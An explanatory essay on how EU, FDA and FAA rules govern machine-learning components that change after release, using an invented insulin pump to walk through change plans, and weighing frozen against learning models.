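The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of this behaviour. The manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

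Other requirements resemble the limits and records used to govern self-adaptive systems. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. It must keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years and data on safety-related decisions for one year.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess every self-evolving safety component, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards (technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance). Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves, and some dangerous ones too if they follow those standards. The regulation is stricter here than the AI Act, under which a product doesn't need an outside assessor merely because it contains high-risk AI.

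The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a plain reading, a component has to keep changing after release to qualify, so a network that engineers trained and then froze might not count. Freezing the model could then spare the manufacturer the outside assessment, giving it a reason to freeze the model that has little to do with how well the model will cope with new conditions.

The regulation still starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Machinery was among the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties until the Omnibus removed it from that list and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the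 AI Act, once those exist. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science.

The treatment of regulated products was the most contested part of the Omnibus. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all of them, arguing that they already had enough rules, and that the dispute nearly derailed the negotiations. The final deal exempted only machinery.

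Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers now face a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The Machinery Regulation does have rules on self-evolving behaviour and on logging safety decisions, so the article goes too far in claiming that it contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. However, the Regulation has no counterpart to the Act's requirements for training data.

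The article also gives the wrong cause for the limbo. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all regulated products, so they would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if it had stayed under the AI Act. The move adds the risk that the Commission's requirements arrive late or turn out weaker. EUROGIP also thinks the result depends on what the Commission writes.

The Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including the duty on feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to carry over Article 43, which exempts planned changes. This may matter little in practice, because the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification also covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

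### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. This guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the FDA reviews each plan along with the device, and the manufacturer must follow the authorised plan.

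A simplified insulin pump shows what goes into one. The pump measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ and gives a correction dose of

$$\text{dose} = \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{F}$$

where $F$ is the number of milligrams per decilitre by which one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. At a glucose of 250, a target of 100 and $F = 50$, the dose is 3 units. The pump learns $F$ from the patient's own data. (The numbers and the plan are invented, and the formula ignores insulin still active from earlier doses.)

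The first part of a plan describes the modifications. For the pump, the learner may move $F$ between 40 and 60, by no more than 10% a week. The description should be specific enough for the FDA to judge each change, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and update procedure that the manufacturer will use for each change. The pump might need at least 14 days of readings, which it would replay with the new $F$. It would reject the change if the simulated glucose fell below 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, more than 4% of the time. If the change passed, the pump would inform the patient and the clinic and keep the old value in case it had to revert. The pump must not install a change that fails, and the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark afterwards to let it through.

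In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. The manufacturer also has to consider how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. This matters for the pump because small changes add up. Four weekly reductions of 10% would lower $F$ by 34%, and the same reading would then lead to a dose about 50% larger. The weekly limit alone would allow this, but the range of 40 to 60 prevents it.

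The guidance covers changes made automatically by software and changes made by people. The manufacturer has to state in the plan which it intends, and whether every device will get the same update or each will adapt to local data. The guidance therefore does not rule out a pump that learns on its own, but nobody at the company or the FDA will check a particular patient's new $F$ before it takes effect. If 10,000 patients use the pump, there may be 10,000 versions of it. The FDA can assess only the range, the tests and the procedure, and the pump has to enforce them itself.

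Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so neither the pump's learner nor the manufacturer can lawfully widen the learner's limits without FDA authorisation.

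### The same update inside and outside the plan

Suppose a patient has become slightly less sensitive to insulin, and after two weeks the pump's learner proposes lowering $F$ from 50 to 45. At a glucose of 250, the dose would rise from 3 units to 3.33. The new value is inside the range, the change is exactly 10%, and glucose is below 70 for 2% of the time in the replay, so the pump installs the update that night. The manufacturer keeps a record of the update and files nothing with the FDA.

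Now suppose the manufacturer had tested values only down to 46 and the FDA had authorised a range of 46 to 60. For the same patient, data and proposed update, 45 would work just as well, but the pump may not install it. A change in insulin doses could affect safety, so the manufacturer needs a new submission with evidence for lower values. Meanwhile, the pump may install 46 as a planned change if the protocol requires out-of-range proposals to be replaced with the nearest authorised value. If the protocol requires the pump to reject them, $F$ stays at 50. A pump that installed 45 anyway would be a version that the FDA never authorised, and the manufacturer would be responsible for it.

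An update can also fall outside the plan even when its value is within the range. If the FDA authorised the pump for adults and a clinic gives it to a child, a value of 45 falls outside the plan because the evidence for the range does not cover children.

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the first update would need no new conformity assessment as long as the technical documentation describes the range and the method. The second would need one only if it also affected compliance or changed the pump's intended purpose. EU medical device law has its own rules on changes, so the manufacturer might need its assessor's approval even if the AI Act requires no new assessment.

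### Frozen and learning models in aviation

Aviation regulators first consider whether the designer still controls the algorithm once the aircraft is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train beforehand and which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The newest collision-avoidance standards, ACAS X, replace logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

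A heater whose operator has frozen only its learning would count as learned AI, even though it still moves among ten gain sets.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they set performance requirements without prescribing a technology. But the existing standards for showing compliance are inadequate because they require engineers to trace each piece of software back to a requirement, which nobody can do for thousands of neural-network weights. The FAA sees more stress testing as one possible substitute for this tracing.

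A developer may collect data in service, retrain the model and release an update, but every new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often the developer can release one. The developer must also consider from the start what conditions the model will meet during the product's life. If conditions later move outside those considered, the FAA handles the problem through its programme for monitoring aircraft in service, as it would for conventional equipment.

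Learning AI has no such route. Since nobody can qualify each version, the FAA concludes that safety assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which it treats as a research topic. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active performance monitoring or repeated certification. It plans to gain experience with AI on lower-risk aircraft first, such as experimental planes and small drones.

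The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning likewise covers models trained offline and frozen at approval, but not learning in operation. The AI Act already required the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops, into account when writing certain aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this obligation to more articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. As with machinery, the obligation does not cover the AI Act's Article 43, which exempts planned changes, so future aviation rules need not include that exemption.

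The FDA and the FAA describe a similar difficulty, which is that nobody can inspect every version a learner might produce. So far, the FDA can authorise a method for producing versions if the manufacturer bounds the results, while the FAA has no accepted way of doing this for aircraft. This may be partly because of what the learner changes, since one number between 40 and 60 is much easier to bound than the weights of a network that interprets images of a runway.

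### Changes that nobody planned

One criticism of change plans is that they help least with the most worrying changes. A manufacturer that can describe a change, test it and set a pass mark already understands it fairly well. For other changes, the manufacturer usually has to go back to the regulator under these rules.

That procedure assumes that somebody decides to make a change and can ask for approval first, but a learning system updates its values automatically. The rule therefore works only if the software can detect that an update falls outside the plan and block it. The pump can do this by comparing one number with two limits. A neural network may gradually start treating one group of patients differently without crossing any written limit, and the manufacturer may not find out until months later.

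The rules also depend on the product changing, but its behaviour can change when the product does not. If limescale builds up on the heating element, the same gains have a different effect, but there is no modification to assess. The AI Act relies on monitoring to catch such changes. Providers must track how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, correct it if it stops complying, and report serious incidents. The European Union has asked the Commission for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Such monitoring finds a problem after the system has behaved differently, possibly in many places at once.

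Requiring a new assessment for unforeseen changes is a clear default, and a reasonable one, since no regulator can list such changes in advance. The Machinery Regulation goes further by banning hazardous changes whether or not anyone foresaw them. But the ban gives engineers no method for preventing these changes. They still have to build the limits, monitors and fallbacks themselves, and an assessor has to judge whether these would handle a change that neither the engineers nor the assessor has thought of.

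The default also assumes that the old version stays safe while everyone waits for a decision.

### The case for and against freezing

Freezing a model means that the test results apply to the version in use, investigators can reproduce a failure, and bad data can't corrupt the model after release. If the insulin pump's glucose sensor reads too high for two weeks, a learning algorithm may lower $F$ as if insulin had become less effective, which raises every later dose. With a frozen $F$, the pump still gives too much insulin while the sensor is wrong, but the error ends when someone replaces the sensor.

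The argument against freezing is that patients, water and traffic change. Suppose the patient takes up running, and one unit of insulin now lowers glucose by 65 instead of 50. A pump with $F$ frozen at 50 still gives 3 units at a reading of 250, so glucose falls by 195 to 55, below the threshold of 70. A pump that may raise $F$ to a limit of 60 can reach that limit in two weekly steps. It then gives 2.5 units, and glucose falls to about 88. This planned learning can't reach the correct value of 65, but it keeps glucose above the threshold.

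Which approach is safer depends on how fast conditions change and how often learning goes wrong. Take a model that fails in 1% of cases when it is new. If it learns every month, suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that raises the failure rate to 10% until engineers remove it a month later. The average failure rate is then $1 + 0.02 \times 9 = 1.18\%$. If the model is frozen instead, its failure rate rises by $d$ percentage points a month until the next reviewed version replaces it after $T$ months, so the average is $1 + dT/2$. Assuming that review catches every fault, freezing is safer when

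$$\frac{dT}{2} < 0.18$$

With one reviewed update a year, this holds only if the failure rate rises by less than 0.03 points a month. With an update every three months, the threshold is 0.12 points a month. Faster review therefore makes freezing safer in a wider range of conditions, so part of the argument against freezing is about slow approval. A change plan can also shorten $T$, because the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a new authorisation each time.

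The averages don't show how the failures are distributed over time. A frozen model gets worse gradually, which gives people time to notice. The learning model usually works well, then fails ten times as often for a month. If the failures are overdoses, a regulator may reasonably accept a slightly higher average failure rate to avoid such months. If all the pumps learn the same fault from shared data, they will also have their bad month at the same time, whereas pumps that learn separately would mostly fail at different times.

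A manufacturer needs to know $d$ to use this comparison, and can't get it from tests done before release. Someone has to measure the frozen model's performance where people use it. FDA official Jessica Paulsen has presented her FDA colleagues' view that AI performance needs monitoring in the environment of use. For the pump, this means comparing each dose's predicted effect with the next few hours of glucose readings, even if the learner is never allowed to act on the difference.
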